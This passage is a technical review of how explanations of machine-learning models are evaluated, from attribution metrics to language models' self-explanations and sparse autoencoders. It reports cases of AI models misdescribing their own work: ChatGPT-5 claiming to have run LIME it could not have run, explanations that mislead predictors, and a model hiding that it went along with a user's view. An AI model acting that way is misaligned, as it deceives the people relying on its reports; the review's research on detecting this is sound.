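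The settings may explain part of the result. Kernel SHAP used only 200 samples per explanation, although one dataset had 1,776 features, so much of its apparent sensitivity could be run-to-run noise. LIME used a very narrow kernel, which can leave most samples with almost no weight. The regression penalty then pulls the coefficients towards zero, and explanations that are always close to zero are stable but uninformative. The sensitivity figures are also inconsistent. LIME's max-sensitivity is lower than its average in three of the ten bands, which would be impossible if both came from the same altered records on the same scale.

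Feature ablation scores high on faithfulness partly because it works much like the metric. The faithfulness estimate removes features and measures how well the changes in output correlate with the attributions, and feature ablation's attributions are also changes in output after removing features. Pereira and colleagues point out this overlap.

Selectivity is also supposed to measure faithfulness. Like a deletion test, it tracks how the output changes as features are removed in order of importance. Kernel SHAP beat LIME on the faithfulness estimate in all ten bands but lost to it on selectivity in eight. The selectivity gaps there were at most 0.033, so the reversal may mean little. A benchmark that reported only ranks would make it look as important as the large gaps on the faithfulness estimate.

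The order on the faithfulness estimate stayed the same from the least accurate band of models to the most accurate, with one exception among the records the models got wrong. But each band mixes the three model types, so the results don't show whether the order would be the same for, say, logistic regression and gradient boosting.

### Thirteen methods on documents

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger comparison of explanations for models that classify scanned documents, label the words on forms and receipts, and answer questions about a page. It scores 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on eight datasets and four models. For each metric, it ranks the methods on every pairing of dataset and model, averages the ranks, and tests whether the differences are statistically significant.

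Occlusion had the best average rank for faithfulness. In this study, it slides a window across the input and replaces several neighbouring words or an image patch at a time. Next came raw attention (the weight the network's attention layers give to each part of the input), feature ablation and integrated gradients. For stability, attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers) ranked first, followed by raw attention, integrated gradients and occlusion. Plain gradients and similar methods ranked near the bottom on most metrics.

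These patterns were broadly similar across the three tasks. But many differences between methods were not significant, and question answering had only one dataset, too few for a statistical test. All four models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so the ranking may not apply to other designs.

Occlusion has the same built-in advantage as feature ablation. The metrics group features as the explanation methods do and replace them with the same values, so most of the faithfulness metrics test occlusion's explanations with nearly the same operation that produced them. Raw attention doesn't replace any features, so its high rank for faithfulness is more informative.

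The three methods that did best overall also gave very different results for the same model. For one document classifier, Saifullah and colleagues calculated the share of the top 10% of features that were image patches rather than properties of the text. It was 18% with integrated gradients, 59% with occlusion and 83% with raw attention. A developer who wanted to know how much the model relies on the text or the image would get a different answer from each method.

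Saifullah and colleagues judged two of the 17 metrics unusable. Monotonicity restores features to a blank input, from least to most important, and gives a score of 1 if the output rises at every step and 0 otherwise. Nearly every explanation scored 0, because a single small dip was enough. The version of infidelity they tested gave almost identical scores to all the methods except the two based on attention.

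Five of the other faithfulness metrics agreed strongly with each other, which seems to contradict LATEC. They may have agreed partly because Saifullah and colleagues standardised the feature groups and replacement values. Another reason is that three of the five are variants of deletion and insertion tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent metrics.

### The value that replaces a deleted feature

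*Back to the Baseline* tested how much deletion and insertion rankings depend on the replacement value. The researchers tried 11 kinds of replacement, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels, on 14,000 explanations of an image network. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement, so someone could choose one that made their favoured method win. The insertion ranking was much steadier on this network, but somewhat less so on a vision transformer.

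The problem arises even in a linear model, such as the earlier credit score, where income contributes 60 points (2 per 1,000 euros) and years in the job contribute 20 (5 per year). The table shows the average score after removing only the first feature. A lower score is better. Once both features are removed, the order of removal makes no difference.

| Replacement | Income first | Years in the job first | Better order |
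|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20 | 60 | Income first |
| Subtract a random number from 0 to 1 | 79 | 77.5 | Years first |
| Add a random number from 0 to 1 | 81 | 82.5 | Income first |

The best deletion order ranks features by their contributions when the replacement is zero, as gradient × input and occlusion do, but depends on the slopes when the replacement is noise. *Back to the Baseline* gives a proof that gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal when the noise is added, but the proof has a sign error. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive slope raises the score, so reversing the gradient's order gives the lowest deletion score. The claim is correct if the noise is subtracted. Either way, the best method depends on the replacement, so the paper's main conclusion stands.

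The steadier insertion ranking isn't necessarily more trustworthy. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement values and gradually restores the original. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each partly restored image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, while most of the deletion score came from more familiar ones. They infer that the insertion ranking largely reflects how the network handles unfamiliar images, which would explain why the choice of replacement values affects it so little. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

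Replacements that removed more information also tended to make the images stranger. Filling the gap with a realistic generated background doesn't solve this, because if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the snow with more snow. The researchers instead compute a special image that leaves the network's last layer with no input, and report a better compromise between removing information and keeping images realistic. But each network then has its own replacement, which complicates comparisons between models.

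This trade-off is a problem for *DocXEval*. Saifullah and colleagues chose the replacements that reduced the models' accuracy least, reasoning that any further drop probably came from unfamiliar inputs. The findings in *Back to the Baseline* suggest that these replacements may instead have removed the least information.

### Testing a metric like a psychological test

Psychologists check whether several examiners give the same patient similar scores. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied this idea to metrics for heatmaps, with images in place of examiners and explanation methods in place of patients. If a metric is reliable, most images should produce the same ranking of methods. Tomsett and colleagues also checked internal consistency, meaning here whether different metrics for the same property give similar results. They found that metrics could be both unreliable and inconsistent with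 each other.

The usual statistic for agreement among examiners is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. An alpha of 0.7 means that images disagree 30% as much as they would by chance.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used alpha to test metrics based on mosaics. Each mosaic has four photographs, two of which show the class being explained, such as cats. Precision is the share of positive attributions that falls on the cats. If a heatmap puts 60 units on the cats and 20 on the cars next to them, its precision is 0.75. On the larger of two networks, alpha for precision reached 0.88 with cats and sports cars and 0.71 with mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On the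 smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. A ranking may therefore be reliable for one model and much less so for another.

Four of the methods also produce negative attributions, so they can be scored on further metrics. Sensitivity is the positive share of the attributions on the cats, and specificity is the negative share of those on the cars. These metrics generally had higher alphas than precision, and Fresz and colleagues count this in their favour. But one method, B-cos, gives almost no negative attributions, so its sensitivity is close to 1 and its specificity close to 0 on nearly every image. The rankings may agree partly because each method has a typical balance of signs, whether or not its heatmaps are correct. Two of the added metrics duplicate others, since the false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity and the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity.

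Fresz and colleagues also checked whether every method scored low on the same mosaics. The correlations between the methods' scores were mostly below 0.8, but some came close to 1 on mosaics of two similar dog breeds, where all the methods did badly. High agreement in this test can therefore mean that the methods are all failing.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied two other tests to explanations that describe concepts inside a language model, such as compass directions. Their measures score how much a concept affects the model's output and how readable it is to people. For test-retest reliability, they scored the same concepts twice and correlated the results. For consistency across data, they scored the concepts on separate batches of text and calculated Cronbach's alpha:

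$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{all}}^2}\right).$$

Here $J$ is the number of batches, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance between concepts of the scores from batch $j$, and $\sigma_{\text{all}}^2$ is the variance between concepts of the total scores over all batches. The totals vary a great deal when the batches agree, because the same concepts score high or low in each batch, but differences between concepts cancel out when the batches disagree.

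Li and colleagues required at least 0.9 on both tests, a conventional minimum, and rejected four measures. One uses a language model to describe a concept and then to predict from the description where the concept will be active. It failed the test-retest check, probably because the language model's answers are partly random. The other three varied too much between batches.

These tests are easier to pass than they sound. A measure with no random step automatically gets a perfect test-retest correlation, and so does an explanation method with a fixed seed. Cronbach's alpha also rises with the number of batches. With ten equally variable batches, as in this study, it reaches 0.9 when the average correlation between individual batches is only 0.47. The total score may then be reliable even though a researcher using a single batch could get quite different results.

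None of these statistics would reject a metric that gave each explanation method its own fixed score. MetaQuantus, a 2023 tool by Hedström and other developers of Quantus, comes closer by testing how a metric responds to changes in the input or the model. The metric's scores and its ranking of methods should stay about the same after a change too small to affect the predictions, but should shift after a disruptive one. The monotonicity metric in *DocXEval*, which is almost always 0, would pass the first test and fail the second, while a random score would do the reverse.

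The second test needs care, however, because a faithful method rerun on the disrupted model should explain that model faithfully too. There would then be no reason for a good faithfulness metric's score to change.

### Automatic scores and human judgement

Li and colleagues asked three people to rate how readable the concepts were. The best automatic measure checks whether the words most tied to a concept have similar meanings. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.70 for the words that activate a concept and 0.80 for the words the concept makes the model more likely to produce. The rejected measure based on a language model did nearly as well on the first kind of word (0.67) but badly on the second (0.12). For the first kind, averaging several runs might have made it reliable enough, though Li and colleagues put the cost at about a dollar per concept.

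The results for counterfactual explanations are less encouraging. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues showed 167 people counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. A typical counterfactual might list which features of a mushroom would have to differ for the model to classify it as edible. Each person rated 12 of the 85 explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The five ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one score.

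This score generally correlated weakly with seven standard metrics, such as how many features the counterfactual changes, how far it moves them, and how close the result is to real records. The correlations also depended strongly on the dataset. Combining more metrics didn't reliably improve predictions of the human ratings and often made the predictions worse.

The study can rule out a close match between metrics and ratings more confidently than a modest one. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but it could easily have missed smaller ones. The explanations also differed little in perceived quality, as their average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale. Even these averages were only modestly reliable, and noise in the ratings limits the correlation any metric can reach. If half the variation in average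 ratings were noise, even a perfect metric would be expected to reach only 0.71.

People judge readability directly, so human ratings are a natural standard for it, though not for faithfulness. These ratings matter to a bank that gives counterfactual advice, because applicants need to understand and accept the advice. A good score for changing few features doesn't show that applicants will do either, so the bank would have to ask some of them.

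### What a ranking can justify

A benchmark can justify a shortlist. If a method does badly on several metrics that work in different ways, across many datasets and models, a bank has good reason to leave it out. The plain gradient methods in *DocXEval* are an example, at least for transformers that read documents. Ranking first is much weaker evidence for choosing a method, especially if the runner-up isn't significantly worse or the metric repeats the winner's own calculation.

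The bank should also check that the benchmark's metrics suit its question. A ranking based on small changes to the input has little bearing on comparisons with the average applicant, and averaging ranks across both kinds of metric would hide the difference.

The bank should next run the two or three remaining methods on its own model, using a few hundred past refusals and at least two replacement values, such as the average applicant's and a randomly chosen applicant's. This would show whether the same method ranks first each time. If the ranking changes with the replacement value, the bank should use the value that matches the comparison it wants to make, and report that choice.

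Even a reliable ranking is an average over many cases. Fresz and colleagues found that the same method could be almost perfect on some images and very poor on others, so the bank should also check how often its chosen method performs badly, and for which applicants.

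## Explanations that language models write about themselves

If the bank uses a language model to assess applications, it can ask the model why it refused Alice. The model might reply that her savings are low and her credit history is short. This reply is a self-explanation, a language model's own account in words of why it gave an answer. It takes one request, whereas LIME or Kernel SHAP would run the model hundreds or thousands of times. But LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers from the model's behaviour, and nothing comparable links a self-explanation to the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no extra information about how that process produced the answer.

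### Why vector distances don't work on prose

Attributions from two runs cover the same features, so a researcher can subtract one list of numbers from the other. Sentences don't line up like this. Suppose three runs explain Alice's refusal as follows:

- Her savings are too low.
- Her savings are not too low.
- She has little money set aside.

One way to turn text into a vector is to count its words. The first two sentences then have a cosine similarity of 0.91 because they share five words, even though the second contradicts the first. The third restates the first but shares no words with it, so their similarity is 0.

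*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) compares ways to measure how strongly an edit alters a prompt or a model's written reasoning. A language model acting as judge measured this better than word probabilities or embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes to represent meaning. Edits to the input generally affected models more than edits to their reasoning, so Le and colleagues consider consistency scores comparable only within one type of edit.

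Researchers can also make the model answer in a form that they can compare. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests prompts that ask for exactly three ranked features, and defines positional instability as the share of the three positions whose text changes when the model gets the same input again. If the model lists savings, credit history and loan duration, and then savings, loan duration and credit history, the instability is 0.67. When the model can choose its own words, rewording "low savings" as "little money saved" also counts as a change. A fixed list of feature names prevents this and makes the overlap measures for attributions usable again. But it also rules out reasons that have to be written in prose, such as "her savings would be enough for a smaller loan".

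Researchers who keep the explanation as prose usually measure whether the model gives the same reasons when they repeat or reword the request, whether it later behaves as its stated reasons imply, or whether the explanation helps someone predict its other answers.

### Repeating and rewording the request

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether a "Nikon D850" in one shop's catalogue is the "Nikon D750" in another's. They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to give an answer, a score for each feature and a counterfactual pair of records that would reverse the answer. One prompt only described the task, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third included ten worked examples.

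For Claude and Llama, the feature rankings from different prompts often had a Kendall correlation between 0 and 0.5. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6. These correlations are low for explanations of one decision by one model, but the prompts differed in more than wording. For example, adding ten worked examples can change how a model makes the decision, and its explanation should then change too.

Randomness probably accounts for little of this disagreement. Teofili and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero, and the results varied by less than 5% over five runs. But those results are averages over many records, which can stay the same while individual explanations change.

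The explanations also conflicted with each other within a single prompt style. When a model scored both whole fields and the individual words in them, the two rankings were often almost unrelated. Another check was how much of the total score fell on the features that the model's own counterfactual changed. For whole fields, this share was 72% to 78% for ChatGPT-5, 28% to 43% for Claude and 6% to 34% for Llama. (The paper's text names Claude as the most consistent model here, which contradicts its own figures.)

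Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had worked out their scores. Claude described a rule of thumb and made clear that it hadn't run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formula, although some replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". LIME requires many separate runs of the model, so ChatGPT-5 can't have run it while writing a single reply. The procedure Llama described changed from one record to the next.

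*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tests a narrower kind of rewording, in which the description of a situation changes but the situation doesn't. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated how aversive their situation was. Their average ratings fell after they called a tool named "reset_state", even though the call didn't change their functional state. Opus 4.5's rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55. All four models failed the test, but they were rating a situation rather than explaining a decision, so the result is only indirect evidence about explanations like Alice's.

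### Checking stated reasons against behaviour

If the model's explanation attributes the decision against Alice to her savings, the bank can test this by raising the savings figure and running the model again. Teofili and colleagues ran this kind of test systematically, using a deletion test that tracked the model's F1 score. They also checked how often the proposed counterfactuals reversed the answer. They compared the self-explanations with explanations from three dedicated methods, which query the model repeatedly.

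| Test | Self-explanations | Methods that query the model |
|---|---|---|
| Area after deleting top-ranked fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Share of field-level counterfactuals that reversed the answer | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The self-explanations did worse in every comparison, and the differences were statistically significant. However, the tests favour the other methods. One of them, CERTA, copies values from other records until the model's answer flips, so its 100% success rate on counterfactuals was guaranteed. CERTA also scores each field by how often changing it is necessary for a flip, which is close to what the deletion test measures. It is fair to conclude that you learn more about a model's behaviour by running it many times than by asking it once to explain itself.

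They also found that Claude's explanations seemed much less faithful when its answers were wrong, but this finding is less secure. The F1 score compares answers with the correct labels, so if the model starts out wrong, deleting a decisive feature may make it right. The curve then rises, and the explanation scores worse because it identified a feature that mattered.

Teofili and colleagues also used self-explanations in a hybrid method, Ellmer. It collects the features that the model names under all three prompts, keeps the most frequent ones, and runs the computationally intensive methods on only those. The results were about as good as with the full search and took as little as a tenth of the computation. Errors in the self-explanations do limited damage here because they affect only which features the other methods examine.

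In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result for large models. They asked ten models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own answer and classified the edited version.

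Larger models were much better at making edits that reversed the answer. The share of edits that did so, called the flip rate, had a correlation of 0.87 with model size and rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The models ranged from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, or about six doublings, so the trend can't continue much further before the flip rate reaches 100%. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important.

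A high flip rate doesn't prove that a model knows what drove its decision. Any competent writer can turn a good review into a bad one by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", and the new version would flip almost any classifier's answer. A small edit is more informative because it shows roughly where the decision boundary lies. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could reverse their own answers with small edits. The edits typically reversed the answer, but the paper concludes that models can't reliably produce good counterfactuals.

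Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to name the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked, but the flip rate fell. Someone who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. It suits prose explanations well because evaluators don't have to compare two texts. They check whether an observer who has read the explanation predicts the model's behavior correctly.

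The largest study of this kind is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It proceeds in four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question from the same dataset, for example about a patient who differs in age and cholesterol.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and guesses how the original model will answer the second question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
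4. The original model answers the second question, which shows whether the guesses were right.

The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible rise in accuracy. If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 would also score 0.30, because it also removes 30% of the errors. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

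Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six are tables on subjects such as diabetes, income and employee resignations, and the researchers turned each record they used into a short description. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. For the tables, the two questions in a pair differ in at most two features, and both describe real records, which avoids impossible combinations such as an executive on an entry-level salary. Five predictors made the guesses, and the researchers averaged the results.

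All 18 models tested wrote explanations that helped. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
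| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The gain rose steadily with model size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. Very small models explain themselves badly, but above a modest size, other factors seem to matter more than size.

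The last column shows what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading explanations, meaning that every predictor was wrong after reading them. These made up 5% to 15% of the total. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, which the explanation gave readers no reason to expect.

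However, "misleading" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. The definition requires only that all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, and some predictors would have been wrong anyway. Counting how often all five are wrong without the explanation would show how many of these cases are due to it.

In the income data, these failures were no more common when race, sex or age changed, even though models may have learned not to mention such characteristics. They were more common when education or occupation changed, which suggests that models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant features. In one exception, an explanation by Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status, although the model's prediction changed when they did.

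### How much of the gap is the model's own inconsistency

If a model answers the same question differently from run to run, even a perfect predictor will sometimes be wrong. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this matters by having two models answer every second question many times, then calculating the score of an imaginary predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer. This highest possible score was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' actual scores were almost the same, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen's was 46% of its highest possible score and Gemma's was only 38%.

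If a model's choice is arbitrary, a faithful explanation would describe it that way. Mayne and colleagues write that they never see this, but their appendix quotes an explanation in which GPT-5.2 describes its choice between two equally deadly crashes as arbitrary. Admitting that a choice was arbitrary earns no credit under the normalised gain, because it doesn't help anyone guess the model's next answer.

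The score also depends on who does the predicting. Without explanations, the predictors often expected the answer to change when it didn't, probably because the question had changed. Explanations reduced this error from 17–39% of such cases to 12–20%. The two strongest predictors made fewer errors without explanations, and their figures imply normalised gains of about 23–24%, compared with 33–36% for the other three. This comparison is approximate because the two strongest predictors saw a smaller sample of questions. An explanation that helps a weak predictor may therefore give a strong one little new information.

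### Whether another model could explain it just as well

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help, regardless of its source. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
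| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, self-explanations helped predictors more than explanations from another family did, even when the other explanations came from stronger models. All the differences are statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other family's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned did not depend on self-knowledge.

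In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's mentioned several factors, including salary, age and education. The models gave different answers to a second question, which described someone with longer service and more education. Five predictors tried to predict each model's second answer from an explanation of the first. All five were right when they read that model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

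This could be introspection, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 may associate short service with resignations, which would shape both its predictions and anything it writes about resignations. A second copy of GPT-5.2, asked to explain an unknown forecaster's prediction, might well give the same reason. If the copy's explanations helped as much as the original's, introspection would not be needed to account for the result. The distinction may not matter to the bank, since the explanation is useful either way.

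### Other tasks and human readers

These results are limited mainly by the type of question. Every question has two possible answers, so the predictor only has to guess whether the answer will change. Tables also supply ready-made similar cases, which most uses of language models lack. Even so, the average gain ranged from 42.8% on the diabetes data to 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where some explanations made predictions worse and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. When Mayne and colleagues extended the test to questions about social stereotypes, with similar cases written by a language model, the two models they tried scored 2.9% and 9.4%.

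In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) included human readers as well as language models. The original questions were yes-or-no puzzles, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and the follow-up questions varied them in several ways, for instance by changing "all" to "some". Explanations helped both kinds of reader, though different readers benefited most on different follow-up questions. Accuracy rose by about 0.30 for a weaker language model and 0.15 for a stronger one. Readers could decline to guess, so the rise may partly reflect greater willingness to answer.

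In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had three small models answer questions about passages of text in their own words rather than with fixed answers. The predictor had to predict the model's exact reply to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many more replies it got right with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Rise in exact matches (percentage points) |
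|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| Most important sentence, according to an attribution method | 10 to 17 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Most important words, according to an attribution method | −1 to 1 |

Attributions that a language model had rewritten in more fluent prose raised accuracy by only about 2 points, so fluency contributed little to the usefulness of explanations. Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning again came from information about the task. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when the predictor guessed Llama's replies and 18 when it guessed other models' replies. In one case, the reasoning was simply that the passage didn't mention the office that the question was about.

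### Do the tasks or the metrics explain the disagreement?

Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations are informative compared with no explanation at all, while Teofili and colleagues found that they are unreliable compared with methods that query the model many times. The findings are compatible because the studies use different baselines. An explanation that removes a third of a predictor's errors is clearly better than none, but it still leaves two-thirds of them.

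The two studies also asked for different forms of explanation. Teofili and colleagues asked for a number for every field or word, with no instructions on how to calculate it, while Mayne and colleagues let the models write freely, which models are better at. A model may well be able to state a rule, such as that different model numbers mean different cameras, without being able to divide its decision into 37 numerical shares.

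Mayne and colleagues' results, which range from 6.0% to 42.8%, suggest that the task matters even when the metric stays the same. Within a single task, the metric can change which model does better. In the entity-resolution study, ChatGPT-5 gave the most faithful feature scores, but Claude's counterfactuals worked more often. Comparisons between step-by-step reasoning and explanations written afterwards are especially inconsistent. The reasoning was far more useful in Hong and Roth's study of passages, but slightly less useful in their study of yes-or-no questions. It was clearly less useful for Qwen models in Mayne and colleagues' study, where it was five times as long as the final explanation. A claim about whether self-explanations are faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the task, the format and the test. Scoring the same explanations by both deletion and simulatability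 would show how much of the difference comes from the metric.

*From Plausible to Actionable* also points out that asking for an explanation can change a model's answer, as can small differences in wording that a person would ignore. This affects all these tests, and it means that an explanation may describe a decision the model would not have made without the request. A bank can avoid this problem by requesting an explanation with every decision, rather than only when an applicant complains, so that the request is part of the system it tests and uses.

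### Training models to explain themselves consistently

Researchers have also tried to train models so that their explanations match their behaviour. An early example is *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024). A model might explain a refusal by stating that nobody with savings under 1,000 euros should get a loan, then approve someone with 500. To reduce such contradictions, the method generates related questions, with answers and explanations that fit the original explanation, and trains the model on them. Explanations became more consistent on both related and reworded questions. But when a smaller model generated its own training data, consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms while accuracy fell by 5.4%.

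*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) judges explanations using attributions, which estimate how much each input word mattered. It ranks the words by their importance to the answer and to the explanation, and trains the model to prefer explanations for which the two rankings agree. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of school science questions, the average rank correlation measured with LIME rose by 23.9%, and that of the worst explanations by 92.6%. These are relative gains, so a correlation of 0.10 that rose by 92.6% would reach only 0.19. Gains were smaller when the trained model explained the untrained model's answers, which suggests that training changed how the model chooses answers as well as how it explains them.

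Counterfactual simulation training rewards simulatability directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied it to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They inserted cues into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the original model rewrote its reasoning to make the cue's influence explicit, until the simulator predicted correctly or ten attempts had been made. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

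To measure the results, Hase and Potts combined two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}.$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects from the reasoning. A model that always attributed its answers to the cue would have perfect recall, but its false alarms would reduce its G-mean to zero. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall from 12% to 87% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with false alarms below 3%. The G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. Answer accuracy changed by only 1 or 2 points in most cases.

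In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut after a husband had said he was saving it, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and gave reasons that didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong but still gave the same answer, and it now disclosed the user's influence by writing that it would "align with your perspective".

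Asking models for faithful reasoning was much less effective than training them. Even with its best prompt, which described the test in detail, another model, Qwen3-235B, scored 25 points lower than it did with training. Before training, the Qwen models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters were equally open, both scoring 35%. Afterwards they scored 61% and 70% on cues they hadn't seen in training.

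The improvement has limits. Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. On more varied follow-up questions without cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Training on one kind of question didn't carry over to the other. A bank couldn't assume that a model trained to disclose the influence of a professor's opinion would also disclose the influence of an applicant's postcode. The method also requires written reasoning. Monitors that watch AI agents read such reasoning too, along with the agents' actions, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that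 several properties that allow this monitoring are weakening.

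## Explanations built from a network's internal parts

If a bank can't rely on its language model's own explanation of why it refused Alice, the bank can examine what the model computed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this by looking for features, which are patterns a network represents internally, and circuits, which are subsets of its components said to carry out a task.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

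As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. One entry in the list may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites the activations $h$ as a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds the original from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

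Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible, while $\sigma$ or an added penalty keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. The TopK version keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, with an encoder direction that it responds to and a decoder direction that it adds to the rebuilt activations. Researchers describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as those with adverbs of frequency.

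Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested run-to-run consistency in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same language model, using the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed for the SAEs' initial weights.

Features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature in one SAE its own partner in the other and makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. Suppose feature A has a cosine of 0.90 with X and 0.80 with Y, while B has 0.85 with X and 0.10 with Y. The algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65, because pairing A with X would leave B with Y, for a total of 1.00. Paulo and Belrose matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with cosines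 of at least 0.7.

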